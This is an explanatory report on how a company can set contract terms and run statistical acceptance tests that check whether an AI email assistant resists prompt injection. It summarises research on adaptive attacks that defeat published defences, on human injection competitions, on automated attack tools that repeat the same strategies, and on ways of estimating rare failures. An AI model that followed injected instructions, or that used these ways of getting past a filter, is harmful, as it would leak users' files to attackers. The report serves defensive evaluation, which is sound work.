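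A repair may also be incomplete. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked one known jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". If each copy of an attack had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through a similar repair, an attacker who sent 100 copies would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The supplier should measure how often the repaired assistant fails on the known text before the company switches sending back on.

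The company can add these terms to its schedule:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Practice | The supplier limits trial runs per customer and investigates accounts that repeatedly submit hidden instructions |
| Incoming messages | The company accepts at most 100 messages a year from an unknown outside address, and also counts near-identical messages from all addresses together |
| Lockout | The mail server suspends the assistant's messages to outsiders after three confirmed wrongful sends in a day |
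| After any wrongful send | The company may suspend sending at once, without proof of a breach; within four hours the supplier reruns the message 1,000 times and reports how often it works |
| Repair | If the message works more than once in those runs, sending stays off until the supplier has repaired the assistant and measured the repair on the same message and on reworded copies |

The threshold in the last row allows for chance successes. A text that works on 1 run in 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 reruns, but less than a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding more than once.

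## Testing whether the limit is met

The supplier has to show that attacks on its assistant succeed in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts on each route. Zhao compares this to a driving examination, in which the examiner follows a set protocol and decides whether the learner passes. In the same comparison, finding weaknesses to repair is like giving driving lessons, because an instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly. An acceptance test checks the limit, using a decision rule that both sides fix in advance. The tester makes a number of attempts, called trials, and accepts or refuses the assistant according to how many times it fails. The result depends on the test attacks resembling real ones and the grader making no mistakes, though *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark for a language-model grader with an estimated error rate.

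### Trials without a failure

The simplest rule accepts the assistant only if it never fails. An assistant with failure rate p gets through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The company wants this to be at most 5 percent when p is at the limit, which gives the number of trials:

(1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0)

| Limit | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
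| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 5 in a million | 599,145 |

The rule of three comes from the same formula. ln(0.05) is about −3, and for a small limit ln(1 − p0) is about −p0, so n is about 3/p0.

At ten seconds a trial, one copy of the assistant would finish 29,956 trials in three and a half days. Public test sets are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that failed on 1 request in 10,000 would have a 95 percent chance of passing all 520. A perfect score on AdvBench supports an upper bound of 0.57 percent on a model's failure rate, which is 57 times the mail company's limit.

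### What 95 percent confidence means

The 5 percent in the formula is the consumer's risk, the probability that the test passes an assistant whose failure rate is just over the limit. A worse assistant is less likely to pass. The probability that a passing assistant meets the limit also depends on what share of the assistants tested are over it, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

Suppose 100 suppliers submit assistants, of which 90 fail at just over the limit and 10 fail at a tenth of the rate it allows. On average, 4.5 of the bad ones pass by luck, and about 7.4 of the good ones pass, because even they sometimes fail a trial. So 38 percent of the accepted assistants are bad, even though the test catches 95 percent of bad assistants, as designed. To work out the probability that the assistant it has just bought is bad, the company would also need some idea of the quality of the assistants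 on the market.

### Allowing some failures

If the tester sees k failures in n trials, the exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the failure rate U at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

When k is 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. One failure in 29,956 trials raises the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, so the company would reject the assistant. The assistant may still meet the limit, because a single failure is unsurprising even when the true failure rate is several times lower than the limit. The corresponding lower bound is under 2 in a million.

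The supplier bears the producer's risk, which is the probability that the test rejects an assistant that meets the limit. An assistant that fails on 1 attempt in 50,000, one-fifth of the allowed rate, would still fail the zero-failure test 45 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit. A supplier would either raise its price or decline to sign.

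A plan that allows failures is fairer to the supplier but takes more trials. The number of trials in each of these plans keeps the consumer's risk at 5 percent:

| True failure rate | Passes with 0 failures allowed, 29,956 trials | 1 allowed, about 47,440 trials | 5 allowed, about 105,130 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 75% | 98% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% | 57% |
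| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.003% |

Engineers plot each column as an operating characteristic curve, which shows the chance of passing at each true failure rate. Every curve starts at 100 percent for a perfect assistant and falls to 5 percent at the limit. The zero-failure curve starts to drop immediately, while the five-failure curve stays at about 95 percent or above until the failure rate reaches a quarter of the limit, then falls steeply. The five-failure test therefore separates good assistants from bad ones much better.

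The difference grows when the assistant has to pass on all four routes. The assistant that is five times better than required would pass all four zero-failure tests only 9 percent of the time, but all four five-failure tests 92 percent of the time. At five cents a trial, the full set would cost about $21,000 instead of $6,000. The company should choose the five-failure plan because the extra cost is cheap compared with refusing a good product.

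Each of the four tests can keep the 5 percent standard, because the mail company accepts the assistant only if it passes all of them. An assistant that breaks the limit on one route has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that route's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises dividing the 5 percent among the tests when someone wants to claim that all the bounds hold at once, but the mail company only has to decide whether to accept.

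Ranking two suppliers takes a larger test than accepting one. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to support a limit of 1 percent, but that distinguishing a model that fails 0.5 percent of the time from one that fails 1 percent of the time takes about 3,700 trials on each, with a 20 percent chance of missing the difference.

### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the result is clear early. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that learns to control machines, proposes adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves money, but the pass rule must be designed for it. Suppose a supplier sees one failure in 29,956 trials, where none is allowed, and asks to continue to 47,440, where one is allowed. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5 percent, but an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit now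 has two chances to pass, so the combined risk is 7.6 percent. If the supplier may keep extending up to the five-failure plan, the risk is about 13 percent.

Abraham Wald worked out a sound way to stop early in the 1940s, for factories that inspected goods in batches. The sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates, one that the buyer wants to refuse and one that the supplier should be able to pass with. For the mail assistant these could be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. After every trial, the tester calculates

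Λ = (probability of the results if p is 1 in 10,000) / (probability if p is 1 in 50,000)

Each failure multiplies Λ by five, and each trial without one lowers it by 0.008 percent. The two risks determine the values of Λ at which the test ends. If both risks are 5 percent, the tester accepts the assistant when Λ falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, refuses it when Λ reaches 19, and otherwise continues testing. An assistant that never fails passes after about 36,800 trials, and each failure adds about 20,100 trials. The tester refuses an assistant that fails twice in the first 3,400 trials.

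For an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 55,000 trials for the sequential test. A test with a fixed number of trials and similar risks would need about 91,500. The sequential test takes longest for assistants with failure rates between the two values, so the contract should also specify a maximum number of trials and what happens when the test reaches it.

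Newer methods let anyone watch the results and stop at any time. *CELEUS* (2026) applies one of them, the e-process, to language models. An e-process is a running score that starts at 1. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds. A tester who rejects the hypothesis when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting it if it is true.

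Here the hypothesis is that the assistant's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the score is 1/Λ. It reaches 20 after about 37,400 trials without a failure, a quarter more than the zero-failure test needs. The zero-failure test is the riskiest version of this bet. Its score reaches 20 soonest, after 29,956 trials, but falls to zero at the first failure.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to testers who choose each case based on earlier results. That freedom is useful when searching for failures, but in an acceptance test it would let a supplier's tester switch to weaker attacks whenever the score fell. The contract should therefore specify how the tester chooses attacks, even if it doesn't specify when testing stops.

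Stopping when the measured rate seems to have settled is riskier. An assistant at the mail company's limit would get through its first 1,000 trials without a failure 90 percent of the time, and the measured rate would stay at zero throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software for ending evaluations early that includes a safeguard against this. When the measured success rate is below 1 percent, the software multiplies its uncertainty by five before checking whether to stop. This delays stopping but doesn't hold the consumer's risk at 5 percent.

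### The dispute over error bars

Developers of language models have only recently begun to report error bars, the ranges that show how far chance could have moved a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to do so with the standard textbook formula. If a model fails on a share f of n questions, the 95 percent range is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many modern tests have too few questions for this approximation. When a model gets everything right, f is 0 and the range shrinks to zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so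 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found a much larger error for agents that operate a computer. With three runs per task, a common number in that field, the textbook range contained the true value only 25 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian range or the Wilson interval, an older formula whose range doesn't shrink to zero width when a test finds no failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports the Wilson interval. In simulated tests with 15 yes-or-no results, Wilson's 95 percent range contained the true value 96 percent of the time. The range from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, contained it 69 percent of the time.

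Both sides agree that the textbook formula works for ordinary scores on thousands of questions, but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a size at which it becomes safe. For a rare failure, the formula's accuracy depends on the number of failures, so even 30,000 trials can be a small sample. An assistant at the mail company's limit would produce only about three failures in 29,956 trials. If the company used the textbook formula with a one-sided 95 percent bound, it would accept an assistant with one failure, and the consumer's risk would be 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

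Wilson's formula does better but still falls slightly short here, because it would accept an assistant after about 27,050 trials without a failure, which gives a consumer's risk of 6.7 percent. The exact bound suits a buyer better, because a buyer wants a guarantee about the worst case rather than accuracy on average. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious because it usually gives wider ranges than necessary, which is a fair complaint about a research paper's error bars. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found the exact method's drawbacks modest, so the company should write that method into the contract.

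### Many trials of one attack

All of these methods assume that the trials are independent. A tester who writes 300 attack texts and tries each one 100 times has run 30,000 trials, but if each text either always works or never does, the last 99 runs of each add no information.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to check whether a limit was met. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A reader can work out the share of prompts that failed at least once but not the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

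Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same text are no more alike than runs of different texts and 1 if they always agree. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a text that has worked once will work again. With m runs per text, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here is what happens to the 30,000 trials. The last column assumes that success rates vary between texts according to a beta distribution.

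| ρ | Effective trials | Chance that an assistant at the limit never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | 12% |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 50% |
| 0.5 | about 590 | 86% |
| 1 | 300 | 97% |

If a text that has worked once has only a 10 percent chance of working again, the consumer's risk is already 50 percent. Kaur warns that the effective number is an approximation and shouldn't go into the exact bound, which requires a real count of independent trials. The tester should use a model of the variation between texts instead.

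Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the error bar three times as wide, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways to choose 100 school mathematics problems. The score typically varied between draws by 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. In the second case, error bars that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

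Qiu also shows that a small pilot can predict this loss of precision. A pilot on 15 other questions estimated the increase at 3.49 times, compared with 3.52 in the main data. The correlation has to be measured separately for each kind of test, since it was 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A pilot for the mail assistant would probably contain no failures, in which case it could not be used to estimate ρ. The best available evidence would come from rerunning any text that works and counting how often it works again.

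Running the same texts more times can't make up for having too few texts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but the estimate for the wider population stays uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample. Attackers will write their own texts, so the mail company needs to know the filter's accuracy on the wider population.

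### Counting attackers instead of messages

The mail company's contract makes this harder, because it requires the tester to practise as an attacker would, for up to 10,000 runs, before measuring the failure rate. Kaur argues that a campaign like this is one trial, however many probes it contains, because each probe depends on the results of the one before. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed.

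If any text can make the assistant fail, but only very rarely, a few campaigns and 30,000 fresh runs are enough. If a few hidden texts make it fail every time, each campaign either finds one or doesn't, and the tester would need 29,956 campaigns that find nothing to support the claim that the limit is met. Those campaigns would take 300 million practice runs and cost $15 million at five cents per run.

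A more realistic test might have 59 campaigns. If none finds a reliable text, the company can be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of such attackers would find one. With 200 attackers a year, up to ten could still succeed. If those ten each sent 100 messages that always worked, the recipient check would miss 50 files.

If the lockout stops each attacker after three blocked sends, an average of only 0.16 files per successful attacker gets past the check before the lockout, or 1.6 files a year for ten attackers. Meeting the tolerance of 0.1 would then take about 950 campaigns without a find and 9.5 million practice runs. That is a lot of testing, but about a thirtieth of what would be needed without the lockout. This reduction disappears if attackers use approved addresses.

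The company should therefore ask for the result of the five-failure test on each route, and also how many independent campaigns were run and how many found a reliable text, because the test result alone would falsely reassure it about attackers who practise.

### Rates too low to test

Safety engineers have faced a harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of 1 in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one computer would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

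Engineers also could not avoid this problem by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied that method to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. On the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. A supplier that points to a falling attack success rate after each patch is making the same extrapolation, and attackers may not follow the trend.

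Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If the flight computer received one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 1.3 years. The mail assistant fits this exception well because it meets about 55 attacks a day and a tester can run thousands of copies at once. Its limit is hard to demonstrate because independent attacks are scarce, not because testing takes too long.

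Proof can reduce testing where part of a system can be analyzed mathematically. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that may fail on one input in a billion. Sampling alone would take about three billion tests. If analysis proves the program correct on all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by probability, and the tester samples only the rest, three million tests are enough. Nobody can yet prove much about how a language model will respond to an email, so for the mail assistant, proof helps only with the ordinary code around the model.

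Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing can't establish very low failure rates. They used Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates those probabilities with the results. They showed that if someone starts with no useful knowledge, a long period without a failure gives only about an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. If the mail company began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 29,956 trials without a failure, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful send in the next 20,000 attacks.

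### Adding evidence from before the test

Better prior evidence can shorten a test. Suppose design reviews and results from earlier versions make the company 90 percent sure, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 50,000. It has no firm opinion about how the other 10 percent is spread across higher rates. Many priors fit this description, and a supplier would naturally choose a favourable one.

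*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a way to prevent that. The assessor updates every prior that fits the stated evidence and reports the least favourable answer. In this example, the worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 50,000 and the rest just above the limit. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the assistant meets the limit is then at least

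0.9 × (1 − g)^n / [0.9 × (1 − g)^n + 0.1 × (1 − p0)^n]

where g is 1 in 50,000. This reaches 95 percent after about 9,300 trials, less than a third of the number in the zero-failure test. Unlike a confidence level, it is also a direct statement about the assistant in question.

The saving depends entirely on the company's initial belief of 90 percent. An assistant just over the limit would complete 9,300 trials without a failure 39 percent of the time, so the test would give little protection if that belief was too generous. Starting from 50 percent, the company would need about 36,800 trials, more than if it had ignored its prior evidence. The belief must also rest on evidence about the same kind of failure and attacker, and about a version close to the one under test.

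An assessor can also include doubts about independence in the calculation, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can even become less confident as the failure-free runs accumulate. A long series of successes might mean that the software is reliable or that the tests keep repeating one another, and an assessor who can't rule out the second explanation has to take it more seriously as the series grows. The mail company would be in that position if its supplier reported a million blocked attacks without saying how many different attacks there were.

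## Choosing the test attacks and scoring the results

A supplier could report that its component blocked a million different attacks and still have tested the wrong ones. The grader might also have marked some successful attacks as blocked. More trials reduce random error but fix neither problem, and when the permitted failure rate is 1 in 10,000, both problems can matter much more than random error.

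### Whose attacks the bound describes

An acceptance test measures the failure rate for the tester's attacks, while the mail company cares about the attackers' own:

p(test) = Σ F(x) × T(x)

p(real) = Σ F(x) × A(x)

F(x) is again the share of runs on which text x makes the assistant fail. T(x) is the probability that the tester picks x, and A(x) is the probability that an attacker sends it. If no text is more than r times as likely to come from an attacker as from the tester, then p(real) is at most r × p(test). So if r is 100, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on p(test) gives a bound of 1 in 100 on p(real). If attackers send texts that the tester could never have picked, no finite r exists and the test gives no bound on p(real).

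Suppose the assistant follows hidden instructions in Portuguese half the time, but the tester wrote attacks only in English. If 1 percent of real attacks are in Portuguese, they alone cause 100 wrongful sends a year, fifty times the limit, but the test would show no failures however long it ran.

The contract therefore needs a written procedure for choosing attacks. The tester could list the attackers' goals, techniques and languages, along with the ordinary tasks the assistant might be doing when attacked, and pick a combination at random for each trial. The choice has to be random because the formulas for confidence bounds don't apply to hand-picked attacks.

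### Fixed attacks, adapted attacks and human testers

| Source of attacks | What the result estimates | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The failure rate on known attacks | One or a few runs per attack | The supplier may have trained on the same attacks |
| Attacks adapted to the system | How often one search method succeeds with a given budget | Hundreds of runs per task | A weak search makes a weak defence look strong |
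| Human testers | How often these people succeed | Prizes or wages, and weeks of work | Effort and skill vary widely |

Fixed benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are useful for checking that an update hasn't made the assistant worse, but they are poor evidence that it meets a limit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that only changed the prompt let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the tuned ones.

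However, attacks described as "adapted" can differ greatly in strength. Ma and colleagues raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0 to 28 percent, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71 percent. The attacker in Nasr and colleagues' test received the filter's confidence score after each try, which shows whether a new wording is closer to getting past the filter. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models behind the filter.

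Results for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, differ even more. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96 percent of the time. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used small models to write and score the attacks, and succeeded 12.5 percent of the time against an eight-billion-parameter version. But their search succeeded on only 17.5 percent of tasks without the defence. Most of the apparent resistance therefore came from a weak search, or from an agent that wasn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. A tester should always run the same search against an undefended assistant of similar ability, because a low success rate against the defended one is little evidence that the defence works if the search rarely succeeds without it.

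Fixed benchmarks can also misjudge how much ordinary work a defence disrupts. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack.

People still find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while people in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The competition had more than 500 participants, so the result is better evidence about a large group than about a typical attacker.

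The published success rates from such competitions need careful reading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The other 204,000 or so attempts count as failures. Most probably did fail, but nobody checked them. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to meet criteria such as hiding the attack from the user. The mail company would count a leaked file as a successful attack even if the answer didn't meet those criteria, so its success rate would be higher.

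Other features of the competition raised the rate. Contestants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger sending an email would have neither piece of information. Contestants could also switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

The $40,000 in prizes comes to about 15 cents an attempt, excluding the cost of running the event. But attempts by one person are not independent, so the number of people matters more than the number of attempts. If 464 people working independently had all failed, the company could be 95 percent confident that at most 0.65 percent of similar people would succeed. At that limit, one or two of its 200 attackers a year could still succeed.

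A competition also goes out of date as models and attacks change. The organisers have repeated this one several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty on agents in the software that customers use. The mail company can best use such events to discover new techniques, which the tester can add to the list for the random draw.

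### Thousands of copies of a few attacks

Automated attackers can easily produce many successful injections, but these may all exploit the same few weaknesses. He et al. found signs of this in November 2026, when they studied whether collecting more attacks helps developers train safer agents.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and broke 68.75 percent of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39 percent. The researchers then retrained each model to resist the attacks collected from one tool, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by having it imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour.

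They tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that the models hadn't met in training. These are the results for whichever of the three attacks did best:

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
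| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of four settings, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even the largest gap, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks make an agent safer, but it doesn't show that they make it more vulnerable.

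He and colleagues also checked directly whether the attacks repeated the same strategies. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, and another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from an unrelated source. If the tools had kept finding new strategies, the score should have risen as the collections grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early rounds.

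Both tools are supposed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues think repetition explains part of the gap between the retrained agents, but don't claim to have proved it.

A large collection of attacks wasn't harmful in itself. The paper's own tool, which earns an extra reward for a new strategy, produced the most attacks against Qwen3-4B (8,299), and agents trained on its attacks did best in all four settings. The worst result on Qwen3-4B fell to 20 percent with reinforcement learning and to 2.5 percent with imitation.

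The same repetition would weaken an acceptance test. If a tester's 30,000 attacks all use the same three techniques, a pass is almost no evidence that the component resists a fourth. Deleting exact duplicates, as Dziemian and colleagues did, leaves reworded copies. The mail company can ask the tester to group attacks by technique and let no technique make up more than 5 percent of the trials. The tester would then need at least 20 techniques, but a pass still wouldn't guarantee that the component meets the failure limit against each one. If every attacker adopted a single technique that made up 5 percent of the trials, r would be 20, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 500.

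The tester can also estimate how incomplete the list of techniques is, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next attack uses a new technique is roughly the number of techniques seen exactly once, divided by the number of attacks so far. If four techniques appear only once among 2,000 attacks, about one in 500 further attacks should use a new technique. The estimate holds only for attacks from the same source, so a tool that keeps repeating the same techniques will make the list look complete.

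### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some methods try to estimate failure rates too low for an ordinary test to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each attack text in a sample succeeds, then uses the highest rates to forecast the success rate of the best text in a much larger sample.

If q(n) is the success rate of roughly the best text among n, their model says that

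−ln(−ln q(n))

rises in a straight line with ln n when n is large. They fit the line to the ten best texts in the sample. Equivalently, −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of texts grows tenfold. For example:

| Number of texts | Success rate of the best one | −ln q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) | 5.18 |
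| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) | 3.89 |

An attacker who tried a different text in each of the 10,000 trial runs in the company's attack profile might therefore have one that succeeds 0.56 percent of the time, which is 56 times the limit. The attacker would still have to recognise it, since such a text will usually fail on its only trial.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the best request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts were far off. Errors this large are tolerable in a warning but not in an acceptance test, where a factor of two can decide the result.

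The method also assumes that the larger sample comes from the same source as the smaller one, and that nobody adapts the texts in response to the model. Without access to the model's internal probabilities, measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 means running each text tens of thousands of times. The supplier has that access, but the mail company probably doesn't.

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample that version's answers, and weight each failure by

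(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version fails on 100 of 500 runs, and it is 2,000 times as likely as the real model to give each failing answer. The estimate is then (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimating rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in that many. But if the real model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. The method estimates the rate for only one input at a time, so the tester still has to find the dangerous inputs.

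Other researchers try to estimate the probability over the inputs as well. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) proposed either searching for inputs that cause a rare output, or modelling the network's internal activity and calculating how often it would enter the region that produces that output. The search can miss every such input, so an estimate of zero is not evidence of safety. The calculation avoids this problem, but it treats parts of the activity as independent when they may not be.

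Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption mostly leads to overestimates. Their alternative reaches the rare region in stages. If a tenth of cases pass each of six stages, the final probability is one in a million, and no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The staged method was more accurate than the independence method on two of three small models and about equal on the third. But when they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the independence method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A buyer would probably also prefer overestimates to underestimates. They tested networks of one to four layers and estimated the probability of a single piece of text, which is a much simpler case than an assistant that reads email and uses tools.

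### A grader that makes mistakes

After each trial, the grader has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs it reports as failures. The reported failure rate r is then

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term counts real failures that the grader catches, and the second counts harmless runs that it gets wrong. Moving f to the other side gives r − f = p(s − f), so

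p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for failure rates. The correction requires a grader that is better than guessing, meaning that s is greater than f.

Suppose the mail company's tester runs 30,000 trials, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs. An assistant exactly at the limit would fail three times. If the grader catches 80 percent of real failures, it would report about 32 failures in all, but about 30 of them would be false alarms. It would also report about 30 failures for an assistant that never failed.

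The correction gives the right answer on average, but it can't separate these two assistants. Chance alone would typically move the reported total by five or six. The tester also has to estimate f, by having people label a calibration set of transcripts and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

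[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of trials, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and failing transcripts that people have labelled. When p is tiny, the term with m₀ matters most. With 1,000 harmless transcripts and a grader that catches 80 percent of failures, the standard error from that term is about 0.125 percentage points, more than 12 times the company's limit. Reducing the 95 percent margin of error to the limit would take about 601,000 harmless transcripts, many more than the test produces.

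The correction works much better for common failures. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader gives a positive verdict 30 percent of the time, and about 200 labelled transcripts are enough for a 95 percent range less than 10 percentage points wide. For rare failures, the company should have people read every transcript that the grader reports. They would read only about 32 transcripts from 30,000 trials, and if they judged correctly, this would remove the false alarms.

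It would not recover the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only 80 percent, the assistant's confirmed failure rate is 0.8p, and the zero-failure test has to be longer:

(1 − 0.8 × p0)^n ≤ 0.05, so n is about 37,400 instead of 29,956

The company's preferred five-failure test grows from about 105,130 trials to 131,400 on each route. False alarms add to the producer's risk, and missed failures add to the consumer's risk.

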